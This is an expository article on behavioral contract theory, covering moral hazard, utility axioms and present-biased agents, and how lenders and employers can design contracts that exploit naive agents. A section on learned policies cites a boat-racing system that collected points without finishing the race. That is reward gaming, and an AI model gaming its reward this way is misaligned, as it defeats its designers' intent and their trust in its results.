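# Behavioral contract theory and agents without a coherent utility function

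## The standard contract model and what it assumes about the agent

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can set pay and rules for another, the agent, who acts on its behalf. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties what the agent receives to something observable, such as sales or output. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. In these cases the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard.

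To choose good terms, the principal has to predict how the agent would respond to an offer before making it. The standard model assumes that the agent maximizes the expected value of a single, stable utility function. Behavioral contract theory instead gives the agent biases that psychologists have found in people, such as overweighting the present or weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. Researchers have recently begun to apply contract theory to AI systems, and it is an open question which of these agents, if either, a trained neural network resembles.

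### A worked example

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent has three actions, which one can think of as levels of effort, and the principal sees only which of three results occurs.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of a result worth 0 | Chance of a result worth 1 | Chance of a result worth 7 | Expected value to the principal |
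|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

If the principal could see effort, she would pay 2 for high effort and keep 4. Since she cannot, she has to base pay on the result. Suppose she promises to pay the agent t if the result is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. High effort then gives him (5/6)t − 2 on average, moderate effort (1/2)t − 1, and no effort 0.

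Her offer has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint is that the agent prefers the contract to his best alternative, which is worth 0. This means (5/6)t − 2 ≥ 0, so t must be at least 2.4. The incentive constraint is that the agent, once he has accepted, prefers the action the principal wants. This means (5/6)t − 2 ≥ (1/2)t − 1, so t must be at least 3. The smallest bonus that meets both conditions is therefore 3. Expected pay is then 2.5 and the principal keeps 3.5, half a unit less than she would keep if she could observe his effort. Paying for the result worth 1 would only hurt her, because that result is three times as likely under moderate effort as under high effort.

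At t = 3 the agent gains exactly 0.5 from either level of effort, and the theory assumes, by convention, that he breaks the tie in the principal's favor. But if he treats the 5/6 chance as though it were 4/5, he needs a bonus of 3.33. Offered only 3, he chooses moderate effort, and the principal's profit drops from 3.5 to 2.5. Dütting and colleagues list this sensitivity to small errors among the shortcomings of optimal contracts.

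Holmström writes the general problem in the same way. The agent chooses effort e at cost c(e), the result is x, and the contract pays s(x), which the agent values at u(s(x)). The principal maximizes her expected profit, E[x − s(x) | e], subject to

- the incentive constraint: E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′) for every other effort level e′;
- the participation constraint: E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U, where U is the value of the agent's best alternative.

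When the agent dislikes risk, his utility u rises more slowly as pay increases, and the principal faces a trade-off because a flat wage would spare him all risk but give him no reason to work. With two effort levels, the best contract pays s(x) for each result x so that 1/u′(s(x)) = κ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)], where f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the likelihoods of x under low and high effort, and κ and μ measure how tightly the participation and incentive constraints bind. Pay is above the flat wage when the result is evidence of high effort and below it when the result is evidence against. The principal needs to know u to use this formula, so Holmström assumes that the two parties know each other's utility functions and hold the same beliefs about the odds. These assumptions let the principal predict effort she never observes.

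### What a coherent utility function requires

A utility function represents preferences as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) constructs one from a traveler's preferences over three holiday destinations. The traveler likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 0.75, the lottery's expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries obey a few conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. A principal writing a contract needs somewhat more than their theorem covers. The agent must have a coherent utility function, meaning a single scale of value that accounts for the agent's choices across different menus,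 wordings, risks and dates.

The model first assumes completeness, which means that of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Both constraints compare two values, so they have no meaning for an agent who cannot make the comparison. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, studied how a principal should contract with an agent whose beliefs are too imprecise to make such comparisons. Incentives then have to work for every belief in his range, and under certain conditions the only optimal contract is a flat payment plus a bonus. In the example, suppose the agent believes only that high effort succeeds with a probability somewhere between 3/4 and 5/6. The incentive constraint must hold even at 3/4, which raises the bonus from 3 to 4 and cuts the principal's profit to about 2.67. She can now earn more, a profit of 3, by settling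 for moderate effort, which she can get by paying 2 for the result worth 1.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. An agent who would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up with A again and less money. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump. Cyclic preferences also matter for the contract problem, because solving it requires finding the agent's best action. If he prefers high effort to moderate, moderate to none, and none to high, he has no best action for the principal to predict.

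The condition economists call independence lets the theory add up the agent's utility from each result, weighted by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe it as canceling whatever two options have in common. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow" to "B if it rains tomorrow", because the two are the same if it stays dry. The term (5/6)t in the example relies on independence, since it counts the bonus in proportion to its probability, whatever the contract pays for other results. Independence also allows a computer to find the optimal contract by solving one linear program per action, and Holmström's formula to set pay one result at a time. Results can't be treated separately in this way when the agent is loss-averse, because he measures each wage against the wages he might have earned instead.

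Tversky and Kahneman observe that indifference to wording is such a basic assumption that theorists make it without listing it. They cite an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 217 respondents told how many patients survived, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of 336 who saw the same statistics presented as the number who died. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the wording than clinic patients. The contract model treats the terms only as a list of payments. A bonus of 3 for a good result is therefore the same contract as a wage of 3 that the principal takes back after a bad one, and both should produce the same effort.

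The preferences an agent reveals can depend on how the principal asks about them. *The causes of preference reversal*, by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, studies people who choose one bet over another and yet put a higher price on the bet they turned down. It attributes the pattern mainly to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large payoff. A principal who inferred the participation constraint from the agent's asking price could therefore misjudge which offers the agent would accept.

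The standard model also assumes that an option's value does not depend on what else is on offer. The standard solution uses this assumption when it supposes that, under a given contract, removing an action the agent would not have taken leaves his choice unchanged. People who compare options feature by feature may not behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and whose preferences can form a cycle as a result.

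The last condition is that the agent's preferences stay consistent over time. The agent signs on one date, works on another and often collects his pay on a third, but the same u appears in both constraints. If his ranking changes in between, as a present-biased agent's does, terms that appeal to him at signing may fail to motivate him at work. Longer contracts depend on this condition even more. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, reports that the optimal contract over many periods rewards good performance partly through larger payments in later periods, so the agent's effort today depends on how he values money he will receive much later.

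### Unusual objectives and missing objectives

An agent can violate some of these conditions and still be easy to write a contract for. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) surveys work on moral hazard, agents with private information, auctions, incomplete contracts, and exploitative contracts, which profit mainly from the agent's mistakes. Much of this work uses four models of the agent: loss aversion, present bias, dislike of unequal outcomes, and overconfidence. The usual set-up gives the agent one of these traits and makes the principal fully rational, normally a profit maximizer. The principal still solves a problem with a participation constraint and an incentive constraint, and only the formula for the agent's behavior changes.

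An agent's dislike of inequality can change the best contract substantially. Suppose the principal pays a fixed wage and the agent then chooses effort e, which is worth e to her and costs him e²/2. A selfish agent takes the wage and does nothing, so a principal who expects one pays nothing. An agent who dislikes inequality strongly enough works until his payoff equals the principal's. The principal's best wage is then 0.75, the agent responds with an effort of 1, and each ends up with 0.25. This effort is efficient, and the principal gets it without performance pay. Kőszegi also considers a mixed population in which fair-minded agents refuse to end up worse off than the principal. If 80% of agents are fair-minded and the rest are selfish, a selfish principal lowers the wage, and the fair-minded agents lower their effort to 0.6. She cannot tell which kind of agent she has hired, but she can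 calculate her best offer because she knows the proportions and how each kind behaves.

In this kind of departure from the standard model, the agent has a stable but unusual objective. Present bias fits this description less well, because the agent's ranking changes with the date and no single utility function covers all dates. But the size of the bias, β, stays fixed, so a principal who knows β can forecast the change. Most of behavioral contract theory relies on this stability. It drops some of the conditions for a coherent utility function but keeps a few fixed parameters that the principal can learn.

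The other departure is more serious, because no single objective accounts for the agent's choices. Tversky and Kahneman point out that theorists had dealt with earlier anomalies by weakening the axioms, giving up independence in some theories and transitivity in others. Weakening these axioms cannot explain the cancer experiment, because its two versions describe the same treatments with the same survival rates, so any function of outcomes must give each treatment the same value in both. The wording may shift the reference point from which people count losses, which is roughly Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, but a principal would then need a rule for predicting the reference point that each wording produces.

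Sometimes such a rule exists. Tversky and colleagues found that violations of independence or transitivity could not adequately explain preference reversals, and proposed instead that people give payoffs more weight when they set a price than when they choose. A principal could use this pattern. In other cases, the principal has little guidance. People tend to stay with the default option, and Kőszegi concedes that economists have no good theory of why the effect is so strong. He regards the scarcity of models that apply across settings as a central constraint on the field.

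A single strange choice cannot distinguish the two departures. Someone who refuses a fair coin toss may have a strong and stable aversion to losses, or may have reacted to the phrasing. To find out which, one has to estimate the aversion from some choices and test whether it predicts others when the wording, the menu and the stakes change. A complete set of answers proves little by itself because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, anyone who is forced to choose satisfies completeness automatically if preference means nothing more than choice.

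### Contracts with a learned policy

A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that a neural network acquires through training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs score well. A language model maps the text so far to probabilities for what comes next, and an agent built on such a model can also output commands to other software. For a learned policy, "contract" can mean two things. It can mean payoff terms stated to a finished model, such as a prompt that promises a reward for a correct answer. These terms are part of the model's input and leave its weights unchanged. It can also mean the reward rule that developers apply during training, which changes the weights and so helps determine the agent's policy.

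Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, developed the training sense. They compare a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every contingency. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets and collect points without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also treats the language model as the agent. However, the participation constraint has no obvious counterpart in training, because a network cannot decline to be trained. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note another difference, which is that human agents have their own utility functions,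 whereas designers set an AI agent's goal. They then treat the stated reward as that goal, but only observation can show whether training produces a policy that pursues it in new situations.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that contract terms stated to a finished system are an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on them. Its framework measures how strongly behavior responds to the terms and does not presume a best response. A language model usually receives the terms as text, so one of the first things to check is an assumption economists rarely state, that the wording of the terms does not affect the agent's behavior. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a learning algorithm acted as the principal. Over 3,000 episodes, it tried 21 possible shares to offer the agent and ended close to the share that theory recommends. But the agent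 had already been trained to give the best response and then frozen. The result shows that a principal can learn a good contract for an agent that fits the standard model, but it is not evidence that language models fit that model without such training. Paying an AI provider by results instead of by the token, which Dütting and colleagues also discuss, is a separate matter because the money goes to a company.

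A principal therefore needs to know whether a utility scale estimated from some of a network's choices predicts its choices under other wordings, menus, risks and dates. If it does not, a model with a fixed degree of present bias or loss aversion, or a fixed standard of "good enough", might still predict them, and behavioral models would then describe the network better than the standard one. If those parameters also change with the prompt, neither kind of model describes an agent stable enough for the principal to write a contract for.

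## Theory: contracts for agents who do or do not foresee their present bias

A present-biased agent gives extra weight to whatever happens now, so the agent may sign a contract expecting to do one thing and then do another. A principal's potential gain from this depends on whether the agent foresees it.

Economists usually describe present bias with the β–δ model, which Kőszegi credits to articles by David Laibson in 1997 and by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in 1999. The idea that people may fail to foresee their own change of mind is older, and Foschi (2016), in *Behavioural Biases and Contract Theory*, credits it to Robert Strotz's work of 1956. In the β–δ model, an agent at date t values a stream of present and future utilities as

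u_t + βδu_{t+1} + βδ²u_{t+2} + βδ³u_{t+3} + ⋯

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, which is at most 1, measures the bias. The agent discounts by βδ between today and tomorrow, but only by δ between any two consecutive dates after that. If β = 1, the two factors are equal and the agent never changes his mind merely because time has passed.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin about someone who has to write a report. Suppose the report takes him 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. On Thursday he discounts Friday's effort to 0.75, so he would rather wait a day.

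A naive agent believes that his future self will have no bias. He expects to compare 1.5 with 2.25 on Friday and do the work then, so he waits. On Friday, however, Saturday's cost feels like 1.125, which is less than 1.5, so he waits again and bears the full 2.25. A sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that he would put the work off on Friday too. He therefore compares a cost of 1 now with a Saturday cost that feels like 1.125, and writes the report on Thursday. He is still biased, though. If the report were due on Friday, both agents would wait and bear a cost of 1.5 instead of 1.

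In 2001 O'Donoghue and Rabin added the cases between full sophistication and full naivety by letting the agent believe that his future β will be β̂. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a fully naive one has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive one has a β̂ between β and 1. Mild naivety does no harm in the report example. An agent with β̂ = 0.6 predicts that Saturday's cost will feel like 1.35 on Friday, so he foresees the delay and does the work on Thursday. He waits only if his β̂ is above 2/3. But nobody chose the report's costs with his error in mind, and a principal who knows about the error can choose a contract's terms to suit it.

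### A loan for a borrower who misjudges himself

Kőszegi's survey shows how, using a simplified version of the credit market in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi 2010). The borrower is the agent and the lender is the principal. At date 0 a borrower with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 takes a loan of c from one of several competing lenders, who can raise money at zero interest. He repays r₁ at date 1 and r₂ at date 2, and he cannot switch lenders in between. The contract may list several repayment plans, and he picks one at date 1.

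The borrower takes the loan for something he will enjoy later, such as a home repair. At date 0 the benefit and both payments are therefore in the future, and his utility is u(c) − r₁ − r₂. At date 1 the first payment is immediate, so he picks the plan with the smallest r₁ + r₂/2.

Write (r̂₁, r̂₂) for the plan he expects to follow and (r₁, r₂) for the plan he does follow. The lender maximizes r₁ + r₂ − c subject to three constraints:

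- Participation: u(c) − r̂₁ − r̂₂ ≥ U. The loan, repaid as he expects to repay it, is at least as good as his best alternative, U.
- Perceived choice: r̂₁ + β̂r̂₂ ≤ r₁ + β̂r₂. He believes at date 0 that he will prefer the expected plan.
- Actual choice: r₁ + r₂/2 ≤ r̂₁ + r̂₂/2. At date 1 he prefers the other plan. This is the usual incentive constraint.

For a sophisticated borrower the two plans are the same, and the lender gains nothing by offering a choice. Competition pushes profit to zero, so he repays exactly c and borrows until u′(c) = 1. Suppose u(c) = 20√c, which makes the marginal value of credit 10/√c. He then borrows 100, which is worth 200 to him, repays 100 and ends with a utility of 100. No contract that breaks even would give him a higher utility, so his present bias does not make him worse off.

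With a naive borrower, the lender can use the difference between the repayment plan he expects to follow and the one he will actually follow. At date 1 the borrower counts late payments at half their size, so he will accept a late payment up to twice as large as the early payment it replaces. The lender therefore sets the expected plan entirely at date 1 and the actual plan entirely at date 2. At signing, the borrower dislikes early and late payments equally, but each unit he expects to pay early lets the lender collect two units late. If the expected plan is (x, 0), the actual plan is (0, 2x). Zero profit requires 2x = c, so the borrower expects to repay c/2 at date 1 but repays c at date 2.

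A loan of c appears to cost him only c/2, so he borrows until its marginal value falls to 1/2, at c = 400. The loan is worth 400 to him and he expects to repay 200, for a utility of 200. At date 1, paying 200 now and paying 400 later feel equally bad, so the lender can make him prefer to defer by cutting the late payment by a cent. He defers, repays 400 and ends with a utility of 0, the same as if he had never borrowed.

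The lenders earn nothing from his mistake either. Compared with the sophisticated borrower, he took an extra 300 of credit that was worth only 200 to him, so 100 is wasted. A monopolist, however, would earn 400 from him if his alternative were worth 0. It would lend the same 400 but demand either 400 early or 800 late. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that competition affects only how good the contract has to look at signing, so it does not prevent the mistake.

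In their own version of the model, the harm from a payment grows faster than its size, so a borrower is best off spreading his payments. Suppose a loan of c adds c to his utility and a payment of x subtracts x²/200. The sophisticated borrower takes 200, repays 100 at each date and ends with a utility of 100. A borrower with the same β who overestimates it takes 300. He expects to clear the debt with one early payment of about 173, but he actually pays 100 and then 200, and ends with a utility of 50. Even his impatient self at date 1 is worse off than the sophisticated borrower's, because he pays the same amount then and twice as much later.

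Some real contracts have this shape. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a typical credit card, which charges no interest if the customer clears the balance within a month but charges interest on all his purchases if he carries over even one dollar. Many American subprime mortgages combined a steep early rise in payments with a penalty for refinancing. Heidhues and Kőszegi concede that their theory does not convincingly explain why mortgages for safer borrowers rarely have such terms.

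### How a small error becomes an expensive one

The loan problem has the same solution for every β̂ above β, so a borrower who slightly underestimates his bias gets the same contract as one who thinks he has none. With the plans (x, 0) and (0, 2x), the perceived-choice constraint is x ≤ 2β̂x, which holds for every β̂ of at least 1/2. A borrower with β̂ = 0.51 predicts that a late payment of 400 will feel like 204, so he is sure that he will pay 200 early. When the date comes, his true β of 0.50 makes the late payment feel like 200, and he defers. The lender has set the penalty so that an error of only 0.01 in β̂ makes him underestimate his repayment by 200.

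This jump depends on the borrower being certain of his β̂. Heidhues and Kőszegi also solve the problem for a borrower who has a distribution of beliefs about his future β. The outcome then depends on F, the probability he gives to his future β being at or below its true value. For the loan above, their result implies that he borrows until u′(c) = F + (1 − F)β. The table shows the consequences when the true β is 1/2.

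| Borrower's belief about his future β | F | Loan | Utility he expects | Utility he gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 1/2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% chance of 1/2, 10% chance of 1 | 0.9 | 111 | 105 | 99.7 |
| Continuous spread, symmetric around 1/2 | 0.5 | 178 | 133 | 89 |
| Certain that it is 0.51, or any higher value | 0 | 400 | 200 | 0 |

A borrower who thinks there is a 10% chance that he has no bias loses almost nothing. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) measures naivety by this probability, and in its model outcomes change gradually as naivety disappears. But a borrower whose guess is right on average loses 11, however narrow the spread of his beliefs. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that most natural ways of being nearly sophisticated leave F well below 1, so small errors usually cause noticeable losses. The total loss in the bottom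 row is the extreme case.

Borrowers who underestimate their self-control lose nothing by it in this market. A lender could mislead such a pessimist only by letting him think he will put off more of his repayment than he really will. The pessimist already considers his future self too impatient, so this belief would make the contract less attractive to him, and the lender has no reason to offer such a contract. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar difference between optimists and pessimists in tasks with many steps and no lender.

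### Limits on penalties

In the contract for 400, deferring costs the borrower a penalty of 200. Kőszegi considers a law that caps such penalties at a low amount, p. With p = 10, a lender can offer a loan of 100 with 90 due early, and let the borrower replace 10 of that with 20 later. At date 1 the two options seem equally good to him, so he takes the swap and repays 80 and then 20. He still underestimates the cost of the loan, but by 10 whatever its size, so each additional unit of credit appears to cost one unit. He therefore borrows 100, the efficient amount. He expects a utility of 110 and gets 100, the same as the sophisticated borrower.

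Heidhues and Kőszegi analyze a related rule under which lenders must let borrowers move any part of a payment to the later date at a single interest rate. A sophisticated borrower loses nothing, since lenders can offer him a rate high enough to cancel his bias exactly. A slightly naive borrower misjudges his repayments only slightly and is better off than before. A very naive one may still badly overestimate how much he will repay early, and the rule may not help him.

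They see the same principle in American rules of the time. The Federal Reserve restricted prepayment penalties on high-interest mortgages in 2008, and the Credit CARD Act of 2009 banned interest on any part of a balance that the customer had paid within the grace period. Opponents warned that lenders would lend less. Lending also falls in the model, but there the fall is a benefit because naive customers had been borrowing too much.

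The argument for such rules is weaker when lenders cannot tell naive borrowers from sophisticated ones. A naive and a sophisticated borrower with the same β̂ then sign the same contract. The sophisticated borrower repays early on cheap terms, which the naive borrower's penalties fund. Banning large penalties reduces this subsidy and leaves the sophisticated borrower worse off, although total welfare still rises if the naive borrowers are not too naive. Both types would prefer to keep the large penalties, because each borrower expects to repay early.

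### Prices and menus

Present bias also affects ordinary prices. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) studied firms that charge a lump sum at signing and a price for each later use. Consider a gym visit that brings health benefits worth 8 later, costs the gym 5 to provide and takes an effort that varies from day to day. When the customer signs up, he wants to go whenever the effort is below 3. On the day itself, with β = 1/2, the benefits feel like 4, so at a price of 5 he would never go. If the gym charges 1 per visit, he goes whenever the effort is below 3, and the gym can recover its losses through the membership fee.

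A sophisticated customer values the low price because it gets him to the gym. A naive customer values it partly because he overestimates how often he will go, so he overpays for the membership. When the pleasure comes first and the harm later, as in gambling, firms instead set the price above cost. In an extension of the model, firms also choose renewal fees so that every customer who is even partly naive mispredicts whether he will renew.

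A principal may not know how naive a particular agent is. In *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, the principal knows that the agent's tastes will change, while the agent believes they will stay the same with probability θ. The principal cannot observe θ but knows how it is distributed among agents. She offers a menu of contracts and lets agents sort themselves by the contract they choose, which economists call screening.

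The contracts for naive agents are in effect bets on their own behavior. Suppose an agent can choose among three contracts. The first commits him to his original plan. The second pays him 20 if he keeps to the plan and charges him 30 if he does not. The third raises the payment to 30 and the charge to 70. The second contract looks favorable to him if θ is above 0.6, and the third looks better still if θ is above 0.8. If agents' tastes change enough, everyone who bets will abandon the plan and lose. The most naive agents therefore pay 70, the moderately naive pay 30, and the rest choose the commitment.

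The optimal menu that Eliaz and Spiegler derive excludes nobody, gives relatively sophisticated agents a perfect commitment device and exploits the others more heavily the more naive they are. Heidhues and Kőszegi find conditions under which borrowers sort themselves by β̂ in the credit market too. They compare the borrower to someone buying a television on six months' interest-free credit. A more expensive set is a better deal if he pays it off in time, so he picks the most expensive one he thinks he can just pay off. If he is even slightly naive, he fails to pay it off in time.

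### Agents who can pay to become sophisticated

These models treat an agent's naivety as given. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026), each consumer instead sees the contracts on offer and then decides whether to work out how he will behave. He does so if the loss he would avoid outweighs the effort it would take him. So a firm that exploits naive customers more deeply earns more from each of them but has fewer of them.

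Suppose a firm has 90 customers whose costs of becoming sophisticated are spread evenly from 0 to 90, and that when exploitation costs a naive customer d, the firm earns d − d²/90 more from him than from a sophisticated customer. If the number of naive customers were fixed, the firm would choose d = 45 and make an extra 22.5 on each. But at d = 45, half of the customers become sophisticated because that costs them less than being exploited, and the firm's total extra profit is about 1,010. At d = 30, it makes only 20 extra on each naive customer but keeps 60 of them, for a total of 1,200. The risk of losing naive customers thus leads the firm to exploit them less, which also benefits those who remain naive. The firm still exploits them to some extent, because otherwise it would earn no extra profit.

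Balzer and Young show that policies that help when naivety is fixed can backfire in this setting. Competing firms have to make their contracts look as attractive as possible to naive customers or lose them to rivals. Competition can therefore deepen exploitation and push consumers to put so much effort into protecting themselves that they end up worse off overall. Consumer education can also do harm if it mainly reaches people who would easily have become sophisticated anyway. The remaining naive customers react less to bad terms, so a monopolist can exploit them more.

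In the model, a consumer who cannot foresee his own behavior still correctly weighs how much worse off this failure would leave him. Balzer and Young acknowledge that this is awkward. They suggest that he may know in general that a closer look could reveal a mistake, or that the model is a simplified way to represent gradual learning from experience and advice.

### The same contract without a change of mind

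A borrower who pays penalties for late repayment may have time-consistent preferences. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, study an agent whose patience varies at random from one period to the next. He knows this, plans for each case and follows the plan, so his preferences are consistent over time. He may overestimate how often he will be patient, or he may estimate this correctly.

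Heidhues and Kőszegi argued that natural versions of the standard model predict roughly the opposite contract, one that is expensive to repay early but cheap to reschedule, like a business traveler's flexible airline ticket. But in Chatterjee and Garrett's model, a borrower who turns out to be impatient takes his money earlier and gets worse terms for it, even when his beliefs are correct. This is because future consumption is worth more to a patient borrower, so an efficient contract gives him more in total. The lender delays the consumption in that option to stop an impatient borrower from choosing it too.

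The policy implications are quite different. Chatterjee and Garrett find that the agent often consumes too late, whereas Heidhues and Kőszegi find that he borrows too much and repays too late. If the agent's beliefs are correct, a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders cannot make him better off, so a ban on large penalties would not help him. The terms of a contract and the choices made under it may not show which kind of agent signed it. The agent's forecasts are more informative, because a borrower with correct beliefs pays penalties about as often as he predicted, while a naive one pays them more often.

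### What the principal has to know

The exploitative loan requires the lender to know β quite precisely. The late payment of 400 is the early payment of 200 divided by a β of 1/2. If the borrower's β is really 0.6, the late payment feels like 240 at date 1, so he pays the 200 early and the lender collects 200 instead of 400. The lender can know β̂ much less precisely, since any value above β leads to the same contract, at least for a borrower who is certain of his forecast.

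When β differs between borrowers, it can be enough for the lender to know the distribution. Heidhues and Kőszegi solve the case in which a borrower with a given β̂ may have either of two values of β, and the lender knows the probability of each. Each borrower's β must still stay fixed, regardless of the wording or the menu. Chatterjee and Garrett let patience vary, but their lenders know the probability of each level.

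The theory usually holds β̂ fixed as well, but evidence suggests that people revise it with experience. Balzer and Young cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) in which participants at first overestimated how much work they would do later. They became less naive after observing their own behavior, and this carried over to related tasks. Balzer and Young also cite a study of payday loans by Allcott and colleagues (2022), in which only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underpredicted their future borrowing. The rest were right on average, so a lender that assumed its customers were naive would have been wrong about most of them.

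## Theory: present bias in long employment and multi-step tasks

The borrower in the previous section could misjudge himself only once, when he chose a repayment plan, but an employee who makes plans every year can repeat the mistake throughout his career. *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2017) studies an employer who takes advantage of this. She can see the worker's effort and pay for it immediately, so present bias alone does no harm. A sophisticated worker earns enough to cover his effort and match his best alternative, and the employer gains nothing from a long contract.

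However, the employer offers a naive worker two contracts each year. He plans to take the virtual contract from next year on, but takes the real contract each time he has to choose.

### A promotion that is always a year away

Suppose a year's effort costs the worker 10 and produces 40 for the employer, and he could get 20 a year elsewhere. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 0.8. A sophisticated worker earns 30 a year. A naive worker gets the following offer.

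| Contract | Pay | Pay minus cost of effort | Difference from his alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, every year | 22 | 12 | −8 |
| Virtual, first year | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Virtual, every later year | 40 | 30 | +10 |

Englmaier and colleagues call the first year of the virtual contract a probation phase. Today the worker plans to take the real contract for one year and start probation next year. He imagines that next year he will value the later gains of 10 a year at 40 and the loss from probation at 20, for a net gain of 20. He discounts this by βδ = 0.4 to 8, which exactly offsets the 8 he loses this year, so he accepts the job.

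A year later, probation would cost him the full 20 at once, while his bias halves the later gains from 40 to 20. He is now indifferent between starting probation and spending another year on the real contract first. The employer can add a cent to the real contract to make him wait, and he postpones probation again every year. He is free to leave at any time, but he stays because the career he expects satisfies his participation constraint. The career he gets violates it, since he ends up with 12 a year when he could have had 20 elsewhere.

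In general, the worker loses β(1 − β)S·δ²/(1 − δ) a year, where S is what the job produces beyond both parties' alternatives (10 in this example). The loss is largest at β = 1/2, because a worker with β near 1 hardly changes his mind, and one with β near 0 cares too little about the future to accept lower pay for a promise. As with the loan, the contract is the same for every β̂ above β, so a worker who learns about his bias gains nothing until he knows it exactly.

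The employer cannot credibly promise more than 40, because the worker knows that she would close the firm rather than pay him more than he produces. Laws that make firing expensive raise this limit. If ending the job would cost her the equivalent of 5 a year, she can credibly promise 45, and his actual pay falls from 22 to 18. A minimum wage does not help him either, because she demands more effort until he is as badly off as before.

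Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues (2023), in *When Protection Becomes Exploitation*, obtain both results in a simpler three-period model. They cite Leonardi and Pica (2013), who found that after an Italian reform raised firing costs, wages fell slightly, mostly for young workers in new jobs. The model predicts this pattern, but Leonardi and Pica explained it by bargaining between workers and firms, and lower wages alone are not enough to conclude that the workers had misjudged themselves.

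### Exploitation over a finite career

The employer's scheme needs at least two future years, one for probation and one for the reward. If the worker has to retire at a fixed date, the employer has to pay him the full 30 in his last two years. Before that, she can pay him less the further he is from retirement. In the example, he earns 28.40 when two more years lie ahead, 23.07 when ten do and 22.12 when twenty do. Englmaier and colleagues note that older workers tend to be better paid relative to what they produce. They acknowledge that a standard model, in which young workers work hard to build a reputation, predicts a similar pattern.

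Like the lender, the employer has to know β. If she designs these terms for β = 1/2 but the worker's β is 0.6, he values the later gains at 24, more than the 20 that probation costs him, so he starts probation at once. She then earns 30 in the first year and nothing afterwards. The ordinary contract would have given her 10 every year, worth 50 at her discount factor of 0.8.

### When the principal sees only results

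When the principal can't observe the agent's effort, she saves money by spreading the reward for a good year over later years, because several modest raises cost her less than one large bonus that gives a risk-averse agent the same utility. Present bias makes this less effective because the agent undervalues the later raises while he is working. Yılmaz (2013) solved the repeated problem for a risk-averse agent with β–δ preferences. According to Englmaier and colleagues, he found that the principal should do less to smooth the agent's consumption over time.

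A two-period case with logarithmic utility illustrates how much less. Let δ = 1, and suppose the agent signs, works and collects his first wage in period 1, and can neither save nor leave before period 2 ends. With this utility function, the cost of giving him slightly more utility in a period is proportional to his wage in that period. An unbiased agent would exchange a unit of utility in one period for a unit in the other, so the principal sets his second wage, on average, equal to whatever he earned in the first period. If β = 1/2, the agent would give up two units later for one now, so his second wage should average half of his first.

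Yılmaz's principal offers a single contract, so she cannot profit from a plan that the agent will later drop. Englmaier and colleagues add hidden effort to their own model and find that, for a risk-neutral worker, the virtual contract still works. The employer opens the career track only to workers who have just had a good result, and the formula for the worker's loss does not change.

Present bias can also change the form of the contract. In a well-known model of continuous work by an unbiased agent, the best contract is a fixed sum plus a constant share of final output. Hernández and Possamaï (2023), in *Time-inconsistent contract theory*, study sophisticated agents whose discounting makes them change their plans. This contract remains optimal in one of their examples but not in another, where the agent's utility depends on his discounted income. They expect that it is not optimal for most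 time-inconsistent agents.

### Longer contracts can waste less

The naive worker loses more when his career is longer, but he still puts in the efficient amount of effort, so the employer gains what he loses. Loans to naive borrowers, by contrast, did cause waste, because people borrowed more than the credit was worth to them. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-term contracting with time-inconsistent agents*, show that this kind of waste can disappear as contracts get longer.

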